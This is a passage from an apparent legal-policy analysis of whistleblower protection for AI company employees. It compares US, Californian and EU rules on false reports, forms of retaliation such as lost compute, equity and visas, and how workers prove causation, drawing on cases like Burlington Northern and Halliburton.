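| Penalties and compensation under Article 23(2) of the EU Directive | The reporter knew the information was false | The authority or person seeking them, under national procedure |
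| Up to 25% less compensation in Britain | The worker reported in bad faith | Normally the employer |
| Loss of protection under US labour law | The worker knew the statement was untrue or recklessly ignored whether it was true | Normally the employer |
| Damages for defamation in the US | The statement was false, and the speaker was at least careless; often knowledge or recklessness | The person or company suing |
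| Prosecution for a false statement to a US federal agency | The speaker lied knowingly and wilfully about something material | The prosecutor, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Fee award of up to $1,000 under 49 U.S.C. 42121(b) | The retaliation complaint was frivolous or in bad faith | The employer, to the Department of Labor's satisfaction |

Article 23(2) of the EU Directive requires every member state to penalise people who knowingly report or publish false information, and to provide for compensation to anyone harmed. Recital 102 adds that the penalties should not discourage potential whistleblowers. National laws differ considerably. Ireland makes a knowingly false report a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Germany fines people up to €20,000 for knowingly publishing false information, and makes people who report pay for damage caused by grossly negligent false reports. An AI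 researcher in Germany who skipped an obvious check before making a false report could therefore owe damages even if they believed it was true.

The British reduction in compensation is a poor penalty for lying, because a worker who knows that a report is false has no reasonable belief in it, so the whistleblowing claim fails and there is no compensation to reduce. The reduction affects people who reasonably believed their report but made it for a bad reason. An employer can dismiss a liar for misconduct, although an employee with enough service can still challenge the fairness of the procedure.

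In the United States, SB 53 and California Labor Code § 1102.5 don't protect people who knowingly make false reports, but they don't penalize them either. The same would be true of S.1792, a U.S. Senate bill. It would protect an untrue report only if the reporter reasonably believed it, and only if reporting was a "lawful act". Knowingly giving a federal regulator false information about something material is usually a crime, so it usually wouldn't qualify.

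That crime, under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, carries up to five years in prison. The statute covers statements to Congress only in administrative matters and in authorised investigations or reviews, so it may not apply to an informal conversation with a senator's staff. It generally doesn't apply when an employee lies only to a manager, in which case the employer's usual remedy is to dismiss the employee.

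Defamation law matters most when a report accuses an identifiable person. An engineer who falsely tells a journalist that a colleague deleted a safety test may have to pay that colleague damages. In the United States, a public figure must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, while a private person may have to prove only carelessness. The law gives more protection to reports made to a regulator, or to someone in the company with a legitimate interest in them. In Europe, the Directive protects reporters from defamation liability if they meet its conditions and had reasonable grounds to believe the report was necessary to reveal a breach.

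US labour law protects employees who act together over working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. It could protect several researchers who jointly object to a confidentiality agreement, but generally not a lone engineer who warns that a model endangers the public. Employees can lose this protection if they knew a statement was untrue or showed reckless disregard for the truth, but not just because the statement was wrong.

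The fee award in the last row applies to retaliation complaints, not safety reports. Suppose an engineer truthfully reports a weak safeguard to a regulator, and then nobody on her team gets a bonus that year. If she tells the Department of Labor that the company withheld hers to punish her, knowing that nobody else got one, her retaliation complaint may be frivolous even though her safety report was accurate. The department could order her to pay up to $1,000 of the company's legal fees. S.1792 adopts the procedures of 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), which include this award, and doesn't add a larger one.

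A different engineer might make up the claim about the weak safeguard and lose his job for it. If he then claimed retaliation, that complaint could also be in bad faith, but the $1,000 award would not compensate the company for a delayed launch, or the colleague he had accused. Other laws would have to cover those harms. The small cap makes sense for retaliation complaints, because a worker who has just lost a salary might not file one if he risked having to pay a large company's lawyers.

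### Proving what the reporter knew

A worker who brings a retaliation claim has to show that they sincerely and reasonably believed what they reported. Punishing a worker for lying requires proof that they knew the report was false. A court's rejection of the retaliation claim therefore does not establish that the worker lied, and it may be impossible to prove that they did.

In the earlier containment-test example, one employee watched the test and then denied that it had happened. Door records or a video call showing he attended, or his message congratulating the test team, would be strong evidence that he lied. The other employee was honest but misled by the misfiled result, so proof that the company ran the test would show only that he was wrong.

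The harder cases involve partial knowledge. Suppose the company's logs show that the honest employee opened the folder containing the result a month before reporting. He may have read the result, or he may have been looking for another file and never noticed it. To show that he knew about the result, the company would need more evidence, such as a message in which he discussed it. Asking colleagues about the test and telling the regulator what he hadn't been able to check would be evidence of his honesty.

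It is even harder to prove that a warning about the future was knowingly false. An engineer who warns of a 10 percent chance of serious harm isn't lying just because another specialist puts it at 1 percent. The company could prove that she lied about the facts behind her estimate if, for instance, she had invented test results. It could also cite private messages in which she called the risk negligible, though people often write loosely to friends or change their minds.

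A report can also describe a real danger and include a lie. An engineer who correctly reports a weak safeguard might falsely add that her manager laughed when she raised it. The company may fairly object to the invented detail, but it still needs to fix the safeguard.

### When an accusation of lying is the retaliation

An employer that wants to dismiss a whistleblower has a reason to accuse the person of lying, because an honest report may be protected but a lie is not. Even without a dismissal, the accusation can ruin the career of a safety researcher whose work depends on other people trusting her results. The employer may also sincerely believe the accusation and be wrong.

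American courts disagree about who should bear the consequences of a sincere but mistaken accusation. In *NLRB v. Burnup & Sims* (1964), a company dismissed two men who were organising a union, after a colleague said they had threatened to use dynamite. The men had made no such threat. The Supreme Court held that the company had broken labour law even though it honestly believed the accusation, because otherwise a false accusation could deprive the men of the law's protection.

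In *Villa v. CavaMezze Grill* (2017), a federal appeals court reached the opposite result under Title VII, the discrimination law at issue in *Breeden*. Patricia Villa, a restaurant manager, reported that a former general manager had offered another employee a raise in exchange for sex. The employee denied it when the company investigated, and the company dismissed Villa for inventing the story. Evidence in the lawsuit later indicated that Villa had honestly repeated what the employee told her. She still lost, because the company sincerely believed she had made it up and dismissed her for that reason.

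A railway case is closer to what AI workers would face under S.1792. In *Armstrong v. BNSF Railway* (2018), a worker reported that a supervisor had injured him, and the railway dismissed him after deciding from video footage that he had lied. The jury heard that the railway wasn't liable if it honestly believed he had not reported in good faith. It found for the railway, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. The railway statute uses the same 42121(b) procedure as S.1792, but it explicitly limits protection to good-faith acts. The AI bill has no such explicit limit, so a court could decide that the *Armstrong* rule doesn't apply to it. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that an employer's mistaken belief that a worker lied is no defence.

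*Burnup & Sims* has the better rule for safety reports. The employer chooses the investigator, controls most of the records and decides when the evidence is good enough to act. If it dismisses someone by mistake, it should compensate them. The drawback is that managers who investigate carefully may still face liability, and some will keep a probable liar on staff to avoid it.

Even a fairly accurate investigator can accuse more honest people than liars if lies are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 incorrect reports are lies and the other 980 are honest mistakes. An investigator who recognises 90 percent of the lies, but mistakes 10 percent of the honest errors for lies, would accuse 18 liars and 98 honest people. If the investigator mistook only 1 percent of the honest errors for lies, about 10 of the roughly 28 people accused would still be honest. A company should therefore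 require strong proof that a reporter knew the report was false before disciplining them.

The company should also finish investigating the danger before it investigates the reporter, and it should use a different investigator for each. Someone who has just concluded that a report was wrong may be too quick to decide that it was dishonest. The second investigator should be given the evidence about what the reporter knew, and the reporter needs to see that evidence and answer it. The accused manager should have no part in either decision. An outside investigator is preferable when the report accuses senior executives, though the company would usually still pay for the investigation.

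The third safeguard is a rule against disciplining people only for being wrong. Any false-report clause in a company policy also needs this rule. The company can still explain what the reporter got wrong or missed and ask for better evidence next time. Repeating an allegation after seeing conclusive evidence against it may help prove that the reporter is lying, but someone who disputes the evidence or has found a new reason for concern may still be sincere.

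These safeguards will let some liars escape punishment. That is easier to accept if lies are rare and investigators can dismiss them quickly than if a false report can stop a launch for months. Nobody has measured how common such lies are at AI companies or how much disruption they cause.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful missing number is the share of reports that are knowingly false. Researchers could estimate it by having independent reviewers read the complete files for a random sample of unsubstantiated reports. The reviewers would classify each report as probably true, a reasonable mistake, an unreasonable but honest mistake, or a lie. They would also need to record how often they couldn't tell, since forcing every file into a category would hide the uncertainty.

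Finding many lies would not by itself justify protecting only confirmed reports, because some people would lie under any rule. The dispute is about whether a more lenient standard increases lies more than useful warnings. Researchers could test this in New York, where a 2022 amendment gave private employees the reasonable-belief standard that public employees already had, by comparing how reports from the two groups changed afterwards. They would have to allow for the pandemic and the amendment's other changes, such as its coverage of former employees.

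The number of reports alone would not show a reform's effect. As Mechtenberg and colleagues pointed out in 2017, it might stay the same because the reform did nothing, or because workers became more willing to report and employers behaved better. Random safety audits could distinguish between these explanations by finding problems that nobody had reported. Researchers would also need to know how quickly investigators rejected false reports and how much those reports harmed the people accused.

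A better laboratory experiment would give employees incomplete evidence, so that some honest reports turned out wrong. It would vary the penalty for lying and compare two rules, one protecting people who had good evidence and the other protecting only people whose reports proved correct. If penalties removed most of the lies while honest warnings continued, there would be little reason to require confirmation before protecting someone. If false reports stayed common and investigators began ignoring accurate ones, the argument for requiring it would be much stronger.

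Some data on AI companies should come from SB 53, which requires California's Attorney General to publish anonymised, aggregated information about reports from covered employees each year, starting in 2027. Those figures could help if they show how many reports the office investigated, how many it confirmed, and how many it found to be knowingly false. A single total for "unsubstantiated" reports would not separate mistaken reports from knowingly false ones.

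## What counts as retaliation, from dismissal to exclusion from work

A worker who makes an honest, well-founded report can still lose a retaliation claim if the employer's response was not serious enough to count as an adverse action. Dismissal is always serious enough, but a company can also punish a researcher by giving her dull work, cutting her computing budget, or no longer inviting her to the meetings where her team makes decisions. This is informal retaliation, meaning harm without a formal personnel decision, and the law treats it much less consistently than dismissal.

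### What American courts count

Before 2006, federal appeals courts in the United States disagreed about how bad treatment had to be to count as retaliation. The strictest counted only "ultimate employment decisions", such as hiring, dismissing, promoting and setting pay. Others required the terms of someone's job to have become materially worse. The most generous asked whether the treatment would have discouraged a reasonable worker from complaining, and the US Supreme Court adopted that test in *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. White* (2006).

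Sheila White was the only woman in her department at a railway yard in Tennessee. The company had hired her as a track labourer, but her main job was driving a forklift. In September 1997 she complained that her supervisor had insulted her in front of colleagues and repeatedly said that women shouldn't work there. The company suspended him for ten days. It also took White off the forklift and put her on ordinary track work, explaining that her colleagues thought a "more senior man" should have the cleaner and easier job.

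White complained to the federal agency that handles discrimination claims. She complained again in December that the manager who had reassigned her was now monitoring her daily activities. A few days after the agency mailed him the second complaint, he suspended her without pay for insubordination. An internal review cleared her, and she returned with back pay for the 37 days she had missed. A jury awarded her $43,500 for the reassignment and the suspension.

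The company argued that track work was already in her job description and that the back pay had made up for the suspension. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. The forklift job required more qualifications and carried more prestige than track work, and the men in the department resented her for having it. During the suspension, she and her family lived for 37 days without her income, not knowing whether she would get her job back.

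Under the Court's test, treatment counts as retaliation if it is harmful enough that it "well might" dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining. It doesn't have to affect the job. The Court gave the example of an employer that filed false criminal charges against a former employee who had complained of discrimination. The Court excluded petty slights and minor annoyances, but said that how serious an act is can depend on the worker. A new work schedule, for example, may matter little to most people but a great deal to a mother of young children.

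*Burlington Northern* interprets Title VII, the discrimination law, but federal courts also apply its test to Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblowers. California, where many AI workers are, uses a different test. In *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal USA* (2005), the California Supreme Court required that the treatment materially affect the terms and conditions of employment, and declined to adopt the "arguably broader" deterrence test. In *Patten v. Grant Joint Union High School District* (2005), the California Court of Appeal applied the *Yanowitz* standard to whistleblower claims under § 1102.5.

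The California test is less strict than it sounds. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide for employers, calls the state's definition of an adverse action broad because it covers anything reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect on someone's job performance or chances of advancement. Courts also look at the employer's conduct as a whole. In *Yanowitz*, a sales manager had refused to dismiss a saleswoman whom an executive did not consider attractive enough. The manager's superiors then criticised her in front of her staff and asked them for complaints about her. No single incident had to be serious enough by itself to count as retaliation. This matters because informal retaliation usually consists of many small acts.

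SB 53 bans retaliation but doesn't list the forms it can take. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide for lawyers, lists dismissal, demotion, cuts to pay or hours, harassment, and reassignment to undesirable roles as covered by the ban. That interpretation is reasonable, but no court has confirmed it yet. Judges will probably apply the *Yanowitz* standard, since they already use it for § 1102.5.

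### The European list and the Senate bill

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive defines retaliation as any work-related act or omission, prompted by a report, that causes or may cause "unjustified detriment". Article 19 bans retaliation, including threats and attempts, and gives 15 groups of examples. These range from formal decisions, such as dismissal, to ostracism and harm to someone's reputation on social media, which may not appear in a personnel file.

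The U.S. Senate's AI whistleblower bill, S.1792, has a much shorter list. It forbids an employer to "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass" a worker, or to discriminate in any other way in the terms and conditions of employment or post-employment.

| Treatment | Article 19 of the EU Directive | S.1792 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal, suspension or demotion | Named | Named |
| Threats or harassment | Named | Named |
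| Blacklisting | Named | Named |
| Lower pay or changed duties | Named | General words only |
| Poor appraisal or reference | Named | General words only |
| Ostracism | Named | General words only |
| Harm to reputation | Named | General words only |
| Loss of shares | Covered as "financial loss" | General words only |
| Withdrawal of visa sponsorship | General words only | General words only |

A worker in Europe whose manager writes a hostile appraisal can point to the words "performance assessment" in the law. A worker relying on S.1792 would have to argue that the appraisal was discrimination in the terms of her job. She might well succeed, but the outcome would be harder to predict.

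The bill's general wording also leaves it unclear whether harm outside work is covered. In *Burlington Northern*, the Supreme Court read Title VII's retaliation clause broadly, partly because the clause lacks the phrase "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment". S.1792 contains a very similar phrase, so a company could use the Court's reasoning to argue that the bill covers only harm connected with employment. Sarbanes-Oxley has the same wording, and courts have still used the *Burlington Northern* test to decide how serious the harm must be. That helps people who are ostracized at the office, but is less help to someone who faces a smear campaign after leaving. Congress could settle the matter by banning any treatment likely to deter a reasonable person from reporting.

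The European list also covers only "unjustified" detriment, so ordinary management decisions can fall outside it. Courts must decide how much unfairness is enough to meet terms such as "unfair treatment".

### When naming the reporter is retaliation

In 2005 Anthony Menendez, a director in Halliburton's accounting department, told his superiors that the energy company was recording some revenue improperly. His boss, the chief accounting officer, said he was not a "team player" and should work more closely with his colleagues. Menendez complained confidentially to the SEC in November. In February 2006 he sent the same complaint to Halliburton's board, whose reporting policy promised confidentiality.

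Four days later, the SEC told Halliburton to keep documents for an investigation. It didn't say who had complained, but the company's general counsel guessed. He wrote to Menendez's boss and others that the SEC had opened an inquiry into "the allegations of Mr. Menendez", and the boss forwarded the message to 15 people in Menendez's work group, including Menendez. Colleagues began to avoid Menendez. He stopped coming to the office regularly, took paid leave and eventually resigned. By then the SEC had closed its investigation without recommending any action.

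A Labor Department judge decided that none of this was serious enough to be an adverse action. The department's Administrative Review Board disagreed, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Board's decision in *Halliburton, Inc. v. Administrative Review Board* (2014). The court thought ostracism was an inevitable result of telling people that a colleague had reported them for fraud. Because the message came from the boss, they could also have taken it as permission to treat Menendez badly. His boss had already criticised him for not collaborating enough, so losing his colleagues' co-operation could keep him from being promoted.

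Menendez received $30,000 for emotional distress and damage to his reputation. The court did not require him to prove that Halliburton had meant to punish him. Proskauer (2014), a law firm that advises employers, warned that the decision created risks even for companies "acting conscientiously and in good faith". Halliburton could have avoided the risk fairly easily by telling staff which accounting records to keep without saying who had complained.

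The precedent is weaker than it appears. Crowell & Moring's *Fifth Circuit Rejects En Banc Rehearing of Halliburton Decision* (2015) reports that the court's judges voted only 8 to 7 against hearing the case again. Three judges wrote that the court had previously rejected ostracism as an adverse action and held that disclosing a whistleblower's name was not retaliation by itself. The ruling also depended on the facts that collaboration mattered in Menendez's job and that an official investigation was under way.

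Both facts could easily be true at an AI company. Researchers share code, data and computing equipment, so someone whose colleagues stop answering messages can't do much. A company may also identify a reporter without naming them. In the earlier example of the biosecurity tester, the few other people who had seen the results could learn a lot from an order to preserve "all records of concerns about the pathogen test". Article 16 of the EU Directive protects any information from which someone could deduce who made the report. Staff who aren't authorised to handle the report may not be told the reporter's identity without the reporter's consent, and member states must penalise breaches. In the EU, a worker in Menendez's position could complain about the disclosure itself, without first showing that it would deter a reasonable person.

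### Lost projects

Managers often reassign a researcher's project without changing the researcher's title or salary. *Burlington Northern* is relevant because White's reassignment also kept her within her job description but took away the more desirable duties. An AI researcher would therefore need evidence that the old work was more valuable, for instance that colleagues competed for it or that people who did it tended to win promotion. Moving someone from testing a company's newest model to updating old documentation would probably count under either the federal or the California test.

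Companies cancel projects, merge teams and reassign people for reasons unrelated to any report. If the whole team moves, or the new project is about as good as the old one, the reporter has lost little that the law protects, even if they preferred the earlier work.

The case is harder when the reporter has accused the project's manager. Separating the two during the investigation makes sense, and moving the more junior person is often easiest, but that leaves the reporter worse off for having reported. The company would do better to move the manager or let the reporter choose. If it has to move the reporter, it should set an end date and give her comparable work, since a short reassignment on those terms is much less likely to deter anyone from reporting.

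### Computing resources and model access

Training and testing large models requires a lot of computing power, and companies ration it. Suppose eight researchers can each use 100 processors. One of them reports a danger, and her allowance falls to 10 while the others keep theirs. Her salary stays the same, but her experiments now take ten times as long, and she has few results to show at her next appraisal. Justia's *CACI No. 2509. "Adverse Employment Action" Explained*, which reproduces guidance for California juries, quotes the *Yanowitz* decision, under which adverse employment action includes treatment that is "reasonably likely to impair a reasonable employee's job performance". Cutting her computing allowance fits that description well.

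If the company had instead halved everyone's processor allowance to make room for a large training run, she would have no claim. Her claim would also be weak if she lost processors because her experiment had finished. In Europe, it wouldn't matter whether the company took resources away or never assigned them, because the Directive covers omissions.

Loss of access to the models is harder to judge, because the company has a real interest in security. It may reasonably limit who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and tighten those limits after a leak. Such a restriction looks like an ordinary precaution if it applies to everyone in the same role, but much more like punishment if only the reporter loses access and the company can't identify a security concern about her.

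Losing access can also stop a safety researcher from gathering evidence for another report. In *Bailey v. San Francisco District Attorney's Office* (2024), the California Supreme Court held that conduct may be an adverse action if it effectively seeks to withdraw an employee's means of reporting racial harassment. Blocking a researcher from the company's reporting channel would be closely analogous. A court might not extend the holding to blocking her from the test logs, though the employer's purpose could be the same.

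### Meetings and ostracism

According to the Supreme Court, a supervisor who doesn't invite an employee to lunch has normally committed only a petty slight, but excluding her from a weekly training lunch that helps people advance could well deter a reasonable worker from complaining.

At an AI company, the equivalent of the training lunch might be a monthly launch review where a safety researcher presents her test results. If the company keeps excluding her, she loses influence over the launch and the chance to show senior managers her work. Missing one review because the organiser forgot to invite her would be trivial. The company can still exclude her from a meeting about her own report, because the investigators need to discuss it freely.

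Coldness from colleagues is less likely to count as unlawful retaliation. *Burlington Northern* cites a textbook's statement that courts do not treat "snubbing" by supervisors and co-workers as actionable. Menendez won because Halliburton's own actions had caused the ostracism. A company can't make employees be friendly to a whistleblower who has accused them of misconduct, but it can require them to answer her work messages and review her code. If a manager knows they have stopped doing so and lets it continue, her claim is stronger, particularly in Europe, where Article 19 names ostracism and the definition of retaliation includes omissions.

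### Sudden scrutiny and poor appraisals

White said that a manager had started monitoring her after her first complaints, but the verdict in her favour concerned her reassignment and suspension. Extra scrutiny alone is often weak grounds for a retaliation claim. An employer has to check whether a report is accurate, which may mean asking the reporter difficult questions and examining her data. It may also need to search computers if confidential files have reached someone outside.

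Whether an investigation counts as retaliation depends on whom the company examines and what it does with the results. A review of everyone who opened a leaked file is an ordinary security measure. But if a manager goes through two years of expense claims from an employee who reported a concern, and warns her for errors the company ignores in other people's claims, a reasonable colleague would conclude that reporting is dangerous. The warning also makes it easier to dismiss her later.

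In an appraisal, a manager may tell someone who has reported a concern that her code is late, if it is. A poor rating becomes much easier to challenge if it reduces her bonus or her next grant of shares, or if it contradicts what the same manager wrote shortly before the report. In the United States, a critical remark with no consequences would probably fall below the threshold for retaliation. The EU Whistleblower Directive lists negative assessments as a form of retaliation, but she would still have to answer an argument that the criticism was justified.

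### References, reputation and blacklisting

A bad reference can do great damage in a field with so few employers. In *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), a man said Shell had given him a bad reference for complaining of discrimination, and the US Supreme Court held that Title VII's retaliation clause protects former employees. Article 19 also lists references, and S.1792 should apply to them because it covers former workers and post-employment terms.

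An employer can still give an honest reference that includes real weaknesses, or follow a policy of confirming only dates of employment. Calling a former researcher unreliable because she went to a regulator would be retaliation. Such retaliation is hard to detect because a hiring manager may telephone a friend at the old company, and the researcher learns only that she didn't get the job.

Article 19 describes blacklisting as a formal or informal agreement across a sector or industry that may keep someone from finding work there, so a single rejection isn't enough. S.1792 bans blacklisting without defining it. The bill also doesn't mention job applicants, so it isn't clear that a researcher could sue a second company that refused to hire her because she had reported the first.

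Companies can also damage the reputation of someone who reports, for example by telling journalists that she is unstable or was about to be dismissed anyway. A company may correct factual errors in what she said, but revealing her personal history or attacking her competence without grounds goes beyond correction. Lawsuits can also deter reporting, even when the company doesn't expect to win, and Article 23 of the Directive requires penalties for vexatious proceedings against people who report.

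### The employer's case for a threshold

If every unwelcome act after a report could count as retaliation, a manager would have to treat the reporter better than everyone else. He could not give her a boring task or criticise her work without risking a lawsuit. Some managers would avoid her as much as possible, which would leave her more isolated.

Justice Samuel Alito made a legal version of this argument in *Burlington Northern*. He agreed that White should win, but he wanted to count only material changes in employment as retaliation, which would let judges dismiss trivial claims before trial. He thought the deterrence test was too vague. The majority had said that a schedule change might matter enormously to a young mother, and he asked how many other personal characteristics a jury should consider.

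Alito's sharpest objection was that the test could give the least protection to people with the most serious complaints. Someone who has suffered severe discrimination will complain even if she expects to suffer greatly for it, so only very harsh retaliation would deter her, and milder retaliation would be lawful. This problem would be worse in AI safety. A researcher who believes that a model could kill thousands of people might speak up even if she were certain to lose her job, so on Alito's reading her dismissal might not count as retaliation.

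The majority answered that the test concerns only the retaliatory act, not the complaint behind it, so a court should ask whether losing a job would deter a reasonable worker from reporting in general. It obviously would. This resolves the paradox, though it makes the "reasonable worker" standard rather abstract.

The law needs some threshold for retaliation, but that doesn't mean it should count only formal decisions. If employers could freely take away projects, computing power and meetings, they could punish people who report concerns without dismissing them. Minor harm is better met with a minor remedy, since a court can set compensation to match the injury. The judge who first heard Menendez's case, for example, suggested $1,000 as one possible award if his decision on liability was wrong. Defending a small claim can still cost an employer far more than paying it, but a company can reduce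 that cost by quickly restoring a reporter's access or project when she complains, before anyone has to decide whether taking it away was retaliation.

In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed workers to challenge a discriminatory transfer that did them only "some" harm, but kept the requirement of material harm for retaliation claims.

### How common each form is

Surveys suggest that informal retaliation is more common than formal punishment, but most of the evidence is old. The Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit, surveyed about 4,700 employees for its 2011 *National Business Ethics Survey*. Of those who had reported misconduct, 22 percent said that they had suffered retaliation. The survey then asked what form it took, and people could choose more than one:

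- About 64 percent said that managers had excluded them from decisions and work.
- About 62 percent said that colleagues had given them the cold shoulder.
- About 55 percent had missed a promotion or raise.
- About 32 percent said that the employer had demoted them.

These percentages are based on only about 300 people, those who reported retaliation. A larger Australian study found a similar overall rate. A. J. Brown and colleagues surveyed 7,663 public servants in 118 agencies for *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008). About 22 percent of those who had reported wrongdoing said managers or colleagues had treated them badly.

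Neither figure is a reliable estimate for other workplaces. The organisation behind the American survey, by then called the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, put the US retaliation rate at 79 percent for 2020. Retaliation probably did not increase almost fourfold in nine years, so changes in the survey may explain much of the rise. In all of these studies, workers judged for themselves whether their treatment was retaliation. Some will have blamed a report for an unrelated setback, and others won't have known why they missed a promotion. Surveys of current employees also tend to miss people who lost their jobs and haven't found another, so they may understate dismissal in particular.

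None of the three surveys measured AI workers separately or included questions about computing resources or model access. They support the view that the law should take exclusion seriously, but they can't show how often AI companies retaliate this way.

### Unvested shares

Some of the strongest pressure on AI workers comes from how companies pay them. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in shares or similar equity. OpenAI uses both restricted stock units, which become shares after a set period, and profit participation units, which give the holder a claim on future profits.

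Equity normally vests in stages, and someone who leaves early loses the unvested part. While a company is private, employees may be able to sell their vested shares only when the company arranges a sale. An engineer could hold shares worth several years' salary that she can't yet sell, so reporting a concern just before a vesting date or a sale could cost her a lot of money.

It is unclear how much lost equity a court would restore. The remedies in S.1792 include double back pay and compensatory damages, but the bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets a worker recover vested equity and count unvested equity towards back pay or other damages. But they describe the case law as thin and contested, and courts have called such losses speculative because they depend on future share prices. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, a court held that stock options are not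 "wages". This gives employers an argument against including options in back pay, though it doesn't rule out other kinds of damages.

The amounts can differ greatly. Suppose an engineer earns $560,000 a year, half in cash and half in shares that vest during the year. The company dismisses her for a protected report, and she wins her case a year later. The table assumes a court would use the share price on the day of the award, and leaves out interest and other damages.

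| Share price during the year | What she lost | Double back pay, cash only | Double back pay, cash and shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $560,000 | $560,000 | $1,120,000 |
| Tripled | $1,120,000 | $560,000 | $2,240,000 |

If the share price had not changed, doubling the cash back pay would happen to cover her whole loss. If the price had tripled, the same award would cover half. Gitau and colleagues refer to a remedy that covers only 20 to 30 percent of the harm, but they don't show how they reach that range. In this example, the award would fall within it only if the share price tripled and she received single rather than double back pay in cash, since $280,000 would then be 25 percent of her loss. Under a bill that doubles back pay, the shortfall is real but probably smaller than their range implies, unless the worker also loses several years of unvested shares.

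Their proposed amendment would state that back pay includes equity and anything similar. They also suggest accelerated vesting, which would give a successful claimant some future shares early. The amendment would remove much of the uncertainty and make retaliation more expensive. They point out that a payment of $600,000 means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. But the proposed wording doesn't specify which day's share price to use. If a company's value changes quickly, that choice could matter more than the doubling, so Congress should set the date.

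### Work visas

Many workers at AI companies are in the United States on employer-sponsored visas, most commonly the H-1B for skilled workers. If such a worker loses her job, she usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. She may also lose years of progress towards permanent residence. A retaliation case can easily take longer than 60 days, so even a worker with a strong claim may have to leave before it is decided.

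Gitau and colleagues say that S.1792 does not touch immigration status. That claim is slightly too strong, because a court could treat withdrawal of sponsorship as discrimination in the terms of employment. The more serious gap is that the bill can make a company take a worker back and pay her, but gives her no right to stay in the country while she waits for that remedy.

They propose that an employer who withdraws a visa petition, or fails to renew one, because of a protected report has retaliated. A worker who made a credible case that this had put her status at risk would receive permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. They took the idea from the POWER Act, an earlier bill. Protecting the worker when she files a complaint, not only when she wins, is the right way to deal with a 60-day limit, but the Department of Homeland Security would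 have to decide very quickly whether her case was credible.

An employer that dismisses an H-1B worker normally has to tell the immigration authorities, so the withdrawal may be legally required and the retaliation may be the dismissal itself. The amendment should be reworded to clearly cover both, as well as a company that keeps the worker but delays her application for permanent residence. Such a delay may be the most effective threat, because the company doesn't have to say anything. Gitau and colleagues also suggest banning discrimination through "any action affecting the covered individual's immigration status", which would probably cover such delays.

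### Stopping a report before anyone makes it

An employee who stays silent because she fears losing her shares or visa, or because she believes a confidentiality agreement forbids her to speak, has not suffered retaliation, since she never made a report. The ban on waivers in S.1792 helps only people who know their rights and are willing to rely on them.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a report to the Commission, so the SEC was a natural place to complain about OpenAI's agreements. Gitau and colleagues emphasise that the SEC doesn't have to show that an agreement stopped anyone from reporting.

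The SEC brought its first case under the rule against KBR, an engineering company. KBR had asked witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could face discipline, including dismissal, if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. In 2015 the SEC said it knew of no one the statement had stopped from reporting, but KBR still paid a $130,000 penalty and changed the wording to say that employees could go to the government without permission.

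Gitau and colleagues want a similar rule in S.1792. It would forbid employers from impeding or discouraging protected reports, including through non-disparagement agreements that someone could reasonably understand to restrict such reports. Under this rule, a regulator or court could have examined agreements like the ones OpenAI used in 2024 without waiting for the company to take anyone's equity. The rule would still not protect criticism in the press.

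SB 53 already contains part of this idea. Section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, bars frontier developers from entering into a contract that "prevents" covered employees from making the disclosures it protects. But a company could argue that a vague confidentiality clause doesn't prevent protected reports if no court would enforce it against them. An employee reading the clause without a lawyer may not know it is unenforceable. A ban on contracts that *discourage* reports would cover this case much more clearly.

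## How a worker proves that the report caused the treatment

A researcher who loses her job soon after reporting a danger has to show that the report led to the job loss. The company nearly always gives another reason, such as a reorganisation or a missed deadline, and it holds most of the records that would show whether that reason is true. Her claim often depends on how strong a connection the law requires and who loses if the evidence is unclear.

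### Contributing factor and but-for cause

Someone who claims retaliation under Title VII, the federal discrimination law, must prove that the employer would not have acted but for the complaint. The Supreme Court settled this in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013). Most of the American laws that matter to AI workers are more generous and divide the question into two steps:

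1. The worker shows that the report was probably a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the employer's decision.
2. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. If it can't, the worker wins.

Suppose an engineer has missed two deadlines and has also told the state Attorney General that her company skipped a safety test. Her manager dismisses her, partly for the deadlines and partly for the report. Both tests depend on whether the company would have dismissed her if she had not made the report. Under the but-for test she must prove that it would not have, while under the contributing-factor test the company must prove that it would have, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence. Courts don't attach a percentage to that standard, so the table assumes 75 percent for illustration.

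| Chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway | But-for test | Contributing-factor test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | She wins | She wins |
| 60% | She loses | She wins |
| 90% | She loses | She loses |

The tests give different results only when the company had a real complaint about the worker's performance but might have put up with it. Many disputes are probably like this, since few people have a perfect record.

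The engineer must also show that someone who influenced the decision knew about the report or suspected it. This is easy to show if she sent the report to her manager. If she used an anonymous channel, she has to show that the company worked out who wrote it. She can then point to the timing, appraisals that suddenly got worse, changes in the company's explanation, or colleagues who missed as many deadlines and kept their jobs.

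| Rule | What the worker must show | What the employer must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | The employer would not have acted but for the complaint | A lawful reason, which it has to state but not prove |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and S.1792 | The report was a contributing factor | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway |
| Federal contractor statutes | The same, and knowledge plus close timing can be enough | The same |
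| California Labor Code § 1102.5 and SB 53 | The report was a contributing factor | The same, for "legitimate, independent reasons" |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | A report and a detriment | That it had "duly justified grounds" |

### *Murray v. UBS*

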